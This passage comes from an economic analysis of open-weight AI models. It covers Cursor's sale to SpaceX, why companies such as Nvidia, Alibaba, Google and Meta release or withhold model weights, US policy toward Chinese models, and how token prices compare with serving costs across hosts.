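Distribution means already having the customers. 鲍 says 60% of Fortune 500 companies use Cursor. Business customers brought in about $2.6 billion of annualised revenue, according to Republic World's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Anysphere In $60 Billion Deal* (Anysphere is Cursor's legal name). A rival with an equally good product would still have to win over these companies' engineers, and often their purchasing departments. But Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* says Cursor grew from $1 million to $100 million in annual revenue in about a year, so newcomers in this market can win customers fast.

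Finally, big customers want security and legal assurances. They may ask where their code goes, whether anyone has tested the model against attacks, and whether its licence allows their use. These checks matter more with open weights, because the buyer has no closed developer to hold responsible. Harman Kaur, technology chief of the security company Tanium, told Kulp that Chinese open-weight models tend to perform better but that she didn't know whether Tanium should offer them to its customers. Possible US limits on Chinese models would make her choice harder. A builder that has settled such questions can charge for the reassurance, at least until its rivals settle them too. The day before SpaceX completed the purchase, Cursor (2026) announced a certificate called AIUC-1 for the security and reliability of its agents. Rivals can get the same certificate, but it takes time.

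None of these advantages would stop a rich and patient competitor. Usage records and private tests seem the most durable against copycat products, because they improve as long as people keep using the product. The other advantages mostly delay competitors.

### Cursor's revenue, margin and owner

Cursor's annualised revenue grew from $2 billion in February 2026 to $3 billion at the end of April, according to The Decoder. By June it had reportedly reached $4 billion, according to ABI Research.

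Cursor's margins were much worse, with a gross margin that 鲍 says stayed below zero. Until 2026 it relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Simplify, Cursor changed its $20 plan in mid-2025 to cover a fixed amount of computing at API prices. Some customers used this up after a few prompts and got unexpected charges, and Cursor apologised and offered refunds.

Cursor's solution was Composer, its own line of models. In January 2026, its chief executive, Michael Truell, told staff at an urgent meeting that the company had to build its own models. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The output price is a twentieth of Fable 5's, so Cursor has passed much of the saving on to customers,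 as the example of the bare-bones rival would lead us to expect. Cursor has not published a margin that shows how much it kept.

Investors valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in November 2025. SpaceX, which also owns the developer of Grok, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 for $60 billion in stock, about 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue as reported in June. In late November, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. Cursor said it made the deal because SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. The Decoder suggests that growing competition from the companies that supplied Cursor's models was another likely motive.

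SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). That figure includes computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, so it is a poor measure of Cursor's performance. Cursor has shown that a product built partly on someone else's model can bring in billions of dollars and sell for far more, but before the sale it had not shown that it could cover its costs.

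### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cognition

Airbnb and DoorDash are in a much more comfortable position because neither sells AI. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that its 13-model customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. Airbnb had tuned the agent on tens of thousands of customer conversations, and said it had cut the number of people who needed a human agent by 15%. A rival can also download Qwen, but it would not have those conversations, let alone Airbnb's hosts and guests.

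DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, wrote in July 2026 that the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to Gordon. Fang did not describe any further training of the model. DoorDash mainly adds the delivery business around it, with its restaurants, couriers and customers.

In 2024, Airbnb made a net profit of $2.6 billion on revenue of $11.1 billion, and DoorDash made $123 million on $10.7 billion. Neither profit came from open-weight models. Even if Qwen saved Airbnb $100 million a year, that would be less than 1% of its revenue. The two companies are good evidence that an established business can use free weights profitably, but weak evidence that anyone could build a new business on them.

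Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is closer to Cursor. In July 2025 it bought Windsurf, a coding tool that had lost direct access to Anthropic's models while OpenAI was trying to buy it. Three months later, Cognition released SWE-1.5, which it built by training an open-weight model it didn't name with reinforcement learning in its own harness. It worked with the chip maker Cerebras to run SWE-1.5 at up to 950 tokens a second, so Cognition was selling speed as well as coding ability.

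Cognition's annualised revenue from Devin was $73 million in June 2025, before it bought Windsurf, and investors valued the company at $10.2 billion that September. Cognition said it had used less than $20 million of cash since its founding. That compares well with Cursor's negative margins, but it predates SWE-1.5, so the open-weight model can't explain it.

### Rivals can copy features

Companies that make coding tools soon copy each other's features, and AI that writes code speeds up the copying. If every visible improvement gives a product only a few months' lead, the $5 that customers pay for a better product could disappear.

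Defenders reply that a rival can copy a product's visible features but not the records and tests behind them. Cursor's harness is a fair example. Bonifacic (2026) notes in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that when SpaceX renamed the product, it kept the harness that had made the tool popular. The reply is more convincing for software tied into a company's accounts or medical records than for coding tools. Many programmers announced on social media that they had cancelled Cursor and moved to Anthropic's Claude Code, and they seem to have switched easily.

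### Model developers sell products too

A more serious problem is that the developer supplying a builder's model can launch a competing product, and it pays only the serving cost for its tokens while the builder pays full price. Claude Code is also the best example of this. In Cursor's early days, its purchases brought in 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue, an employee said in a report that 鲍 cites. Before releasing Claude Code, Anthropic's executives privately assured Cursor that it was more of a research project than a big commercial push. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

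A closed developer can also stop selling access to its models. Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that the withdrawal would also have helped Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. According to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026), OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December announced a new agreement that keeps its models in SpaceX's tool.

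Perhaps the best argument for building on open weights is that nobody can take back a model that a builder has already downloaded, and its price can't rise far above what hosts pay to run it. Nowlan said he was looking at open models partly because his supplier might release a competing product. Cursor's chief executive put OpenAI's share of user traffic at only about 5%, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*, so by then Cursor could probably have survived the cutoff.

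But a downloaded model becomes outdated. Gradient Flow warns that publishing weights is a business decision developers can reverse, which would force builders to return to closed suppliers or train models themselves. Open weights also don't stop Anthropic from selling a better coding tool. Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, a model developer. *The Cursor Name Is Gone* (Ehsan, 2026) observes that programmers had liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models, and SpaceX may find that neutrality hard to preserve under the Grok name. Cursor was the most successful independent builder and still needed a developer's chips, which should worry smaller builders in the same market.

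### Agents use more tokens

An agent can use many more tokens than a chatbot that answers a question once, because it may read dozens of files, run a test, find an error and start again. If subscribers paying $20 start to use 7.8 times as many tokens, the builder's bill for each rises from $1.92 back to $15, and the margin falls back to 25%. At 10.4 times as many, the builder makes no gross profit.

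Gradient Flow recommends that builders send routine steps to a small, cheap model and save the expensive one for hard decisions. Falling prices help too. Speakers at a September 2026 conference said that open models and cheaper closed ones were helping businesses control their costs, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*.

The other answer is to charge for use, as Cursor did. That protects the builder from heavy users but can make it look like a reseller of tokens. If it buys $19.23 of tokens for a customer and adds 20%, it earns $3.85, a gross margin of 17%. The customer can also see the markup and compare it with a host's price. A builder can earn a much higher margin if it can charge for the finished work. A customer whose agent now does ten times as much might accept a $60 plan, which would leave a margin of 68% on the same $19.23 of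 tokens. Whether customers will pay that much depends, again, on the price of the next-best product.

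## The case that open weights pay only as a way to sell something else

Hosts and builders both depend on somebody training new models and giving them away. Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at RedMonk, calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model" and thinks the companies that give models away need something else to sell.

Open models bring in little money directly. Mozilla estimates that they account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*. If so, customers pay about a twelfth as much for the same amount of work when they use an open model instead of a closed one, and much of that goes to the companies that host the models.

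Amazon's Matt Garman said in 2025 that he wouldn't give away a model that cost billions. He also told analysts that someone would eventually have to charge, according to theCUBE Research's *Matt Garman's AMA Reveals Insights Missing from his re:Invent 2025 Keynote*. Forrester's *What we saw at AWS re:Invent 2025* reports that Amazon was meanwhile selling access to 18 open-weight models from companies such as Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. So a company can profit from free models without paying to train them, which makes it harder to explain why any company pays for the training.

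### Where the idea comes from

The programmer Joel Spolsky gave the best-known explanation of why large public companies were paying programmers to write free software in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*. He argued that a company sells more of its own product if it can turn that product's complements into commodities. According to *Laws of Tech*, he probably drew on a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

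Microsoft did this with the personal computer. It licensed its operating system to IBM but kept the right to sell it to other manufacturers, who soon copied IBM's machine. These manufacturers competed on price, people bought more computers, and each computer needed an operating system from Microsoft.

The strategy can also fail. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, but the software sold poorly and a later owner dropped it. Sun sold computers but promoted Java, a programming language that lets the same program run on any company's machine. Spolsky thought Sun was turning its own product into a commodity. A chip maker or cloud company takes the same risk if it gives away a model that runs just as well on a competitor's machines.

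### When giving a model away pays

Release pays for itself if:

m × S > C + L

S is the amount the free model adds to sales of the complement, and m is the share of that amount the company keeps as profit. C is the cost of training. L is what the company could have earned, after serving costs, by keeping the model private.

Suppose a chip maker spends $500 million on a model it couldn't have sold, so L is zero. If it keeps 75% of each extra dollar of chip sales, it needs about $667 million in extra sales ($500 million divided by 0.75) to break even. The table shows how this figure changes with a lower margin, and with a better model that could have earned $1 billion as a closed one.

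| Profit on each extra dollar of sales | Extra sales needed if L is zero | Extra sales needed if L is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $667 million | $2 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | $15 billion |

Only extra sales count toward S, so a customer who would have bought the chips anyway adds nothing. Nobody can observe what customers would have done without the release, so a company can easily convince itself that S is larger than it is. The condition also gets harder to meet as the model improves, because a better model would have earned more if kept closed, while a developer gives up very little by releasing a mediocre one.

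### Nvidia sells the chips

Nvidia meets the condition most easily. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion and the company's gross margin was 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The $667 million in the example is 0.6% of that quarter's data-centre revenue. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* names Nvidia as the one company with a great reason to be open, because it sells chips to the people who build on open models and learns what they need next.

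Nvidia's spending on models is less clear. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that Nvidia would invest $26 billion in open-weight models over five years, citing a financial filing and Wired's interviews with Nvidia executives. But *Nvidia open weight models* quotes the filing as describing $26 billion of commitments to rent cloud services, partly for research, with no sum set aside for open models. Even if all of it went to open models, Nvidia would need about $6.9 billion of extra sales a year to cover the cost, or 1.6% of its data-centre revenue at the October rate.

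Fear that cheap open models would hurt Nvidia briefly took more than half a trillion dollars off its market value in January 2025, after DeepSeek's releases. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that demand for computing did not fall afterwards. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. This fits the complement argument but doesn't prove it, since closed developers use many of those chips. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses grew fastest, by 195%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These customers seem more likely than most to run open models, but AI clouds also rent chips to closed developers.

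Nvidia also has less reason to train its own models while other companies give theirs away. American hosts run models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's own Nemotron models add only the chip sales that those models wouldn't have brought in. If the Chinese releases stopped, Nemotron would become more valuable to Nvidia. This is probably the best reason to expect that somebody will keep publishing decent models.

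The commentator A Letter a Day suggests a second motive, that customers who pay closed developers for models have less money to spend on chips. Nvidia also wants developers to stay with its hardware, The Decoder notes, and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open-weight models. But Nvidia's chips have competitors, and hosts can already run DeepSeek's R1 on AMD's. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* warns that Chinese chip makers could also make this part of the market more competitive. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, so a free model that runs there on Chinese chips doesn't increase its sales.

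### Alibaba, Google and IBM sell cloud computing and services

A cloud company gains less than a chip maker from the same release, because rival clouds can host the model too. Suppose a cloud company spends $500 million developing a free model, and the model leads customers to spend an extra $5 billion on cloud computing. If the company gets 20% of that spending at a 30% profit margin, it earns $300 million, which is less than the model cost. If it gets 40%, it earns $600 million, which more than covers the cost.

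Alibaba charges customers to run its Qwen models on its own cloud, but they can also run them on Amazon's. With Qwen 3.8-Max, Alibaba responded by releasing a small version under a standard open-source licence and putting the largest one under a licence that restricts commercial use.

Google's free Gemma models are easier to justify. Google makes them by distillation, training a small model on the answers of a larger one, in this case its closed Gemini, so most of the expensive work is already done. Google also gives up little revenue, because customers with hard tasks still have to pay for Gemini. Some Gemma users may also become Google cloud customers.

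IBM sells consulting and software to large companies, as it did when Spolsky used it as an example in 2002. Its Granite models have 30 billion weights or fewer, and customers can run them on their own premises. O'Grady argues that a client who relies on Granite is more closely tied to IBM than one who relies on another company's model.

RedMonk finds that American open-weight models are generally small enough to run on local hardware, while Chinese ones are larger and compete with the best closed models. A business that needs a free replacement for a leading closed model therefore can't count on Google or IBM to supply it.

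### Advertising and state money

It is much harder to say what Meta was selling when it gave away Llama. Meta earns its money from advertising, and a law firm that runs Llama doesn't see more of Meta's ads as a result. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj list indirect benefits such as using outsiders' improvements in Meta's own products, influencing technical standards, and attracting researchers who want to publish. These benefits are real, but Meta could have got most of AI's benefit to its advertising from a private model.

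Google's earlier free products had a clearer purpose. Interconnects quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who wrote in 2011 that Google gave away the Chrome browser and the Android phone system so that no other company could come between its search engine and its users. He thought Google could afford this because software costs almost nothing to copy. Free weights are similar in that other companies pay to run them, but the developer has to pay to develop each new generation. Meta could afford Llama because of its advertising profits, but those profits didn't make Llama itself profitable. Interconnects doubts that Meta's version of the strategy works when taking part costs billions of dollars.

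A government that values having the models doesn't need a complement. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its $8 billion state fund helps support Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Krywko reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI. But $8 billion would pay for only sixteen models at $500 million each, or about six months of research at the rate OpenAI was spending before it launched GPT-5. O'Grady doubts that anyone knows how far the support will stretch as costs rise.

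### Economists' models of the choice

Several economists have tried to work out when a developer would choose to release its weights. Leisten (2025), as summarised in *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), reaches a result close to O'Grady's view. He finds that release can be the most profitable choice if complementary services such as hosting earn enough, and if outside applications increase demand for those services.

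Habibi (2025) treats releasing a model as giving up immediate income from selling access in exchange for faster technical progress. He predicts that a company's willingness to release rises and then falls as its share of the applications that can use the model grows. A plausible explanation is that a company with few applications can't profit much from outsiders' improvements, and one with nearly all of them has few outsiders to learn from. According to Jamison and Yu, Habibi also finds that developers are less inclined to release a model as its quality approaches the best available. Developers therefore have the most reason to withhold the models that builders most want.

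In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), Xu, Wang and colleagues add time. A developer sells to a builder in two periods, and a rival developer arrives in the second. The first developer chooses a fee and how much to publish. Publishing more helps the builder adapt the model, but some of that help carries over to the rival's model. The builder also learns from experience how the first model behaves, and that knowledge doesn't carry over. The developer's best strategy depends on how much the builder learns:

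- If it learns little, the developer expects to lose it anyway, so it publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can.
- If it learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less, to make switching harder.
- If it learns a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and publishes more again, because the builder's experience will keep it from leaving.

The developer is therefore fully open only when it has given up on keeping its customer. Xu and colleagues also find that if a government pays part of the builder's fee, the developer may abandon the low-fee strategy, raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less. The model fits open weights imperfectly, since most developers charge no fee for a download. The nearest equivalent is what Alibaba charges for hosting.

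Using 28 months of data from Hugging Face, Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs. They conclude that developers are counting on later gains, as outsiders' work helps them improve the next model. Among four big developers, only Alibaba's Qwen had a clear short-term benefit, which makes sense for a company that sells cloud services. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

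Jamison and Yu infer the later gains, however. They assume that developers choose the most profitable degree of openness, so they count whatever short-term income can't explain as expected future value. Overconfident or state-supported developers would produce much the same numbers. Every model in the data already had open weights, so the study is about how much else developers disclose and allow.

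Azoulay and colleagues make a broader argument, without a formal model. They expect a few big companies to dominate because these companies control what developers need besides the model, such as computing power and private data. They suggest the best hope for open models is one "rogue" giant that uses openness to compete against the others. They have Meta in mind, and warn that it might change its terms if openness conflicts with its other goals.

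### Meta changes course

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, through its own apps and an API, but kept the weights private, calling the model "not suitable for open sourcing". In August it announced a smaller version, Muse Glimmer, with weights "coming soon", and then a newer version with the same promise. Neither set of weights was out when O'Grady wrote about them later that summer.

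Meta's decision fits the condition above. Once Meta was selling access to Muse through an API, free weights would have competed with its own product, which raised L. The gains from openness were still hard to measure. Meta may also have had safety reasons, but O'Grady thinks commercial motives now explain most delays in publishing weights.

The change mattered because many developers had built on Llama. By the end of 2023, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups used Llama or a direct descendant, by Azoulay and colleagues' count. Developers who wanted a newer base model could switch to others, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and by August 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen. OpenAI had also released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, after years of keeping its language models closed. Open models therefore remained available without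 new ones from Meta, but the supply came to depend much more on China.

### Washington and the Chinese models

RedMonk cites an estimate that Chinese open-weight models' share of businesses' token use on OpenRouter grew from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in mid-2026. Within a week of Kimi K3's appearance in July 2026, the US Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser raised the possibility of sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. American officials and companies had been accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models, accusations that O'Grady calls unsubstantiated.

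Industry responded within days. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and did not mention China. It began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, IBM and Meta, which had just closed its own best model, and had 235 by the end of the week. Microsoft's later copy of the letter lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI, the hosts Fireworks AI and Together AI, and the builders Cognition and DoorDash. Anthropic was the only major AI company that hadn't signed, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*.

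The signatures are some evidence for the complement argument. Most of these companies sell chips, computing or finished products, all of which benefit from free models, and relatively few train large models to give away.

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed a narrower measure, the No Adversarial AI Act. With some exceptions, it would bar federal agencies from acquiring AI developed by companies from countries the US treats as adversaries, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

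If the bill became law, a builder with government customers might have to replace its model. American hosts and builders would bear most of the cost of a full ban. Chinese developers would lose little direct income, since American hosts usually pay them nothing, but the ban would weaken one of their reasons to publish, winning users abroad.

### If the releases stop

If developers stopped publishing weights, hosts and builders would keep the models they have but get no new ones. If the best open model were three months behind the best closed one when releases stopped, it would be fifteen months behind a year later.

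That hardly matters for some work. A model that sorts emails well today will still sort them well next year, and Airbnb's customer-service agent would keep answering the same kinds of questions. But closed models would keep improving at harder tasks, so their developers could charge more. In the earlier law firm example, the closed developer could charge up to $3.50 for a contract review. If the closed model improves until its review is worth $16 to the firm instead of $13, and the open model stays the same, the limit rises to $6.50.

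Hosts would suffer sooner than most builders because they sell access to the newest open models. As customers moved to closed models, hosts would have idle chips and no new models to run on them. Some could rent the chips to developers of closed models instead, at whatever margin those large customers would accept.

A builder like Cursor could keep training the last open model it had. That would narrow the gap for a while, but each round of training would have to supply more of the improvement that new base models used to provide for free. Eventually the builder would have to train its own model from scratch or go back to closed suppliers. Developers with no other business, such as Moonshot, are the most likely to force that choice, because they have no chip or cloud sales to fund the models they give away.

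Builders can prepare to switch models by keeping what they learn separate from any one model. Private tests and records of what customers accepted or rejected remain useful after a switch, but instructions written around one model's quirks often don't. Xu and colleagues advise companies to check, before relying on a model, how much of their experience would carry over to another.

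## Have prices fallen to the cost of serving?

Falling token prices don't prove that AI models have become commodities, because sellers' margins can still rise if the cost of serving falls faster than the price. Suppose a seller cuts its price from $10 to $1 per million tokens while better chips and software cut its serving cost from $8 to $0.20. Customers pay 90% less, but the seller's gross margin rises from 20% to 80%.

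Most hosts still seem to charge well above serving cost for open-weight models, though the cheapest may charge close to it. A given level of ability has certainly become cheaper, but the newest models mostly haven't. These are three separate claims about token prices, and only the one about serving cost tests the argument that hosts compete their profits away.

### The price of a given level of ability

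Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models on three tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME) and fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified). For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on a test by the lowest price any seller charged, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell among the models offering the best value.

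The cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The margins of error are wide, from 2.4- to 11.5-fold for the science questions. The software estimate rests on 13 data points and is compatible with anything from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. On the science questions, the cost of high scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for low scores.

The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated the fall at 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to method. Epoch compared prices per token, which doesn't account for newer models often using more tokens to reach an answer. Its data also went back to 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and covered far fewer models.

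Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better technology on prices from the effect of competition. They assumed that hosts sell open-weight models at little more than the cost of the chips, so they attributed the fall in those models' prices to better technology. On the science questions, the best-value open models got 4.6 times cheaper a year and the best-value models of all kinds got 5.3 times cheaper, which would mean that competition explains little of the fall. But the study can't be evidence for the small markup that the commodity argument predicts, because it assumes one. Open-weight prices would have fallen just as fast if every host had kept a steady 80% gross margin.

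*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* tracks prices by model tier instead of by test score. It fits curves to 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and finds that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. For flagships, the curve explains only 3% of the variation in prices, so there is no clear trend. The other two curves also fit poorly, explaining 19% and 31% of the variation.

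A bigger problem is that the study groups models mainly by price. Flagships are models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so one whose price fell to $4 would leave the group instead of lowering the group's price. The study also finds that prices started falling faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market with a model at $0.14. That is consistent with competition pushing prices down, but the study selected the date that gave the strongest result and then tested it as if it had been chosen in advance, which overstates the certainty.

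### The price of the newest models

OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in November 2025. By April 2026, Willison listed GPT-5.4 at $15 and GPT-5.5 at $30. Newer models tend to write more before they answer, which also raises the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test.

Open-weight models don't reliably get cheaper either. The table shows what DeepSeek itself charged for V4 Pro per million tokens in 2026.

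| Date | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| April, at launch | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| June, after a price cut | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| November, off-peak hours | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| November, peak hours | $1.32 | $3.96 |

DeepSeek made a temporary 75% discount its official price, according to a pricing notice quoted in CodeGrit's *A discount that stayed*. The November prices are for an improved version released in August. It has the same basic design, so serving cost seems unlikely to explain an output price more than four times June's.

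Buyers who waited got a higher-scoring model at a lower price. In October DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, which scores 33 on Artificial Analysis' general index, against 23 for V4 Pro. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Pricing (0813)* (2026), a guide by the hosting company DeepInfra, lists V4.1 Flash at $0.20 for input and $0.60 for output, less than a quarter of what DeepInfra charges for V4 Pro. So the price of V4 Pro's level of ability fell sharply within a few months, even though V4 Pro itself became much more expensive.

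Z.ai's GLM models followed a similar pattern, improving without getting cheaper to use. Z.ai reports that six releases over about 11 months raised their score on an earlier version of the same index from 32 to 60, while the cost per test task stayed at around $0.20.

### One model at eight hosts

The clearest way to look for competition is to compare prices across hosts that serve the same weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro suits this well because its MIT licence lets anyone host it without paying a licence fee. Kimi K3's prices are uniform, but that may be due more to its licence than to competition.

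The prices below are per million tokens in mid-November 2026 and come from DeepInfra's guide. The last column shows the average cost of completing one task from Artificial Analysis' index at each host, taken from its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

| Host | Input | Cached input | Output | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (peak) | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $1.77 |
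| Nebius | $1.32 | $0.040 | $3.96 | $1.85 |
| Novita | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $1.86 |
| DigitalOcean | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $2.20 |
| SiliconFlow | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $2.52 |
| GMI | $1.06 | $0.035 | $3.17 | $2.66 |
| DeepInfra | $1.30 | $0.10 | $2.60 | $2.98 |
| Baseten | $1.32 | $0.132 | $3.96 | $4.95 |

Six of the eight hosts match each other's prices for new input and output, but a task costs 2.8 times as much at Baseten as at DeepSeek. Baseten charges three times as much as DeepSeek for cached text, which makes up most of the input when an agent works through a long task. Baseten is also the fastest, at 13 minutes per task against DeepSeek's 19. SiliconFlow lists the same three prices as DeepSeek but costs 42% more per task, probably because it finds less of the repeated text in its cache. DeepInfra and GMI have the lowest output prices but are among the most expensive for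 these tasks.

In Bertrand's model of competition, hosts also end up charging identical prices, but those prices equal the cost of serving. These six hosts match DeepSeek's list price, and DeepSeek had more than quadrupled its output price since June. Hosts most likely treat the developer's price as a reference point and see little need to go below it.

In June, Token Monopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* compared what 15 hosts would charge for a month's work with 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. DeepSeek charged $91, the next cheapest host, Baidu, charged $160, and the most expensive charged $833. No other host matched DeepSeek's price, although they all had its weights. DeepInfra charged $273 for that workload in June and would still have charged $273 in November, but by then DeepSeek's peak price had risen to $317, which made DeepInfra cheaper than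 DeepSeek at peak rates.

GLM-5.3 shows undercutting more clearly. When it appeared on 18 August, OpenRouter's *Z.ai* (2026) listed Z.ai as the only host, at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. In late November, OpenRouter's *Z.ai* listed 49 standard offers, including some from the same host at different speeds. Twelve matched Z.ai's launch prices exactly, but 27 had a lower input price. The cheapest offer was $0.07 for input and $1.40 for output, and it carried 31% of the model's tokens.

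Competition pushed prices down within about three months. But about a fifth of the tokens still went through offers at Z.ai's full output price, so not every buyer chose the cheapest seller.

### How far prices are above serving cost

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis bases its estimates of serving cost on the cost of owning chips rather than renting them. Its *Agentic Inference Costs* estimates that, for coding agents that receive 50 tokens a second, serving V4 Pro on Nvidia's B300 chip costs about $0.011 per million tokens, and serving GLM-5.3 on AMD's MI355X costs $0.024. These figures are averages over all tokens, most of which are cached input.

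A host that rents its chips pays more than one that owns them. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* assumes that a big cloud company can own a B300 for $2.26 an hour and an MI355X for $1.50. The lowest rents that GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed in September were $3.51 for the B300 and $4.50 for the MI355X. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300's rent at $10.85. The table scales up the serving cost to match these rents and compares it with what OpenRouter's customers paid for input after caching and discounts. The figures for V4 Pro come from OpenRouter's *DeepSeek*, and the averages give more weight to hosts that handled more tokens.

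| Per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cost on owned chips | $0.011 | $0.024 |
| Serving cost on rented chips | $0.017–0.053 | $0.072 |
| Input price paid at the cheapest host | $0.075 | $0.069 |
| Average input price paid | $0.18 | $0.17 |

Input prices understate what hosts earn, because customers pay far more for output tokens. If one token in a hundred is output, the cheapest GLM-5.3 host takes in about $0.082 per million tokens, input and output combined. That is more than three times the cost of serving on chips the host owns, but only 14% above the cost on rented chips. The cheapest price for GLM-5.3 may therefore be close to what the commodity argument predicts, at least for a host that rents. The average customer pays more than twice that price.

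However, these cost figures are probably too low. They assume that the chips are always busy and that most of each request comes from the cache. They also apply to a fairly slow service, while many hosts on OpenRouter deliver 80 to 130 tokens a second. Cost depends heavily on both speed and set-up. SemiAnalysis' first comparison puts the cost of V4 Pro on Nvidia's GB300 at $0.098 for 109 tokens a second, but *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives $0.008 for 103 tokens a second on the same chip. Because these two estimates from the same firm differ twelvefold, the ranking of hosts is much more reliable than any claim about their margins.

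### Z.ai's missing margin

Z.ai's results seem to contradict the commodity argument, which implies that a company shouldn't be able to double its prices while its costs fall if rivals can download its models. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that its average API price had risen by about 101% since the start of the year and that its inference cost per token had fallen by 80%.

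If both figures described the whole API business, it would be extraordinarily profitable. In 2025 its gross margin was 18.9%, so every $100 of revenue came with $81.10 of direct costs. With prices up 101% and costs down 80%, the same tokens would bring in $201 and cost $16.22:

1 − 16.22 / 201 = 92%

Yet Z.ai reported an API gross margin of 24.6% for the first half of 2026.

Part of the gap arises because the figures cover different periods. The margin covers January to June, while the price rise runs to the end of August and the cost figure may too. But direct costs fell only from 81 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 to 75 cents in the first half of 2026. For costs to reach the 8 cents that a 92% margin implies, nearly all of the improvement would have had to come very late in those six months or after them.

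The type of chip is probably more important. Z.ai reports the 80% fall together with its move to more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. It also says GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, was the first model for which it made full use of a cluster of these chips to serve customers on a very large scale. Z.ai tripled the speed of its service on the chips, which by itself would cut the cost per token by two thirds, and now says they cost about as much as mainstream imported ones. If the 80% is the fall in the cost of serving on Chinese chips, they started out much more expensive than imported chips, and Z.ai's average cost fell by less than 80%.

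Z.ai's average price also depends on which models customers choose. It can rise when they move to more expensive models, even if no model's price changes, and fall when they move to GLM-5.3-Flash, which sells for a tenth of GLM-5.2's price. API revenue also appears to include coding subscriptions, whose use has grown more than 23-fold since January. Z.ai reports subscription price rises separately from the 101%. A subscriber who uses more tokens for the same fee raises Z.ai's costs without adding revenue.

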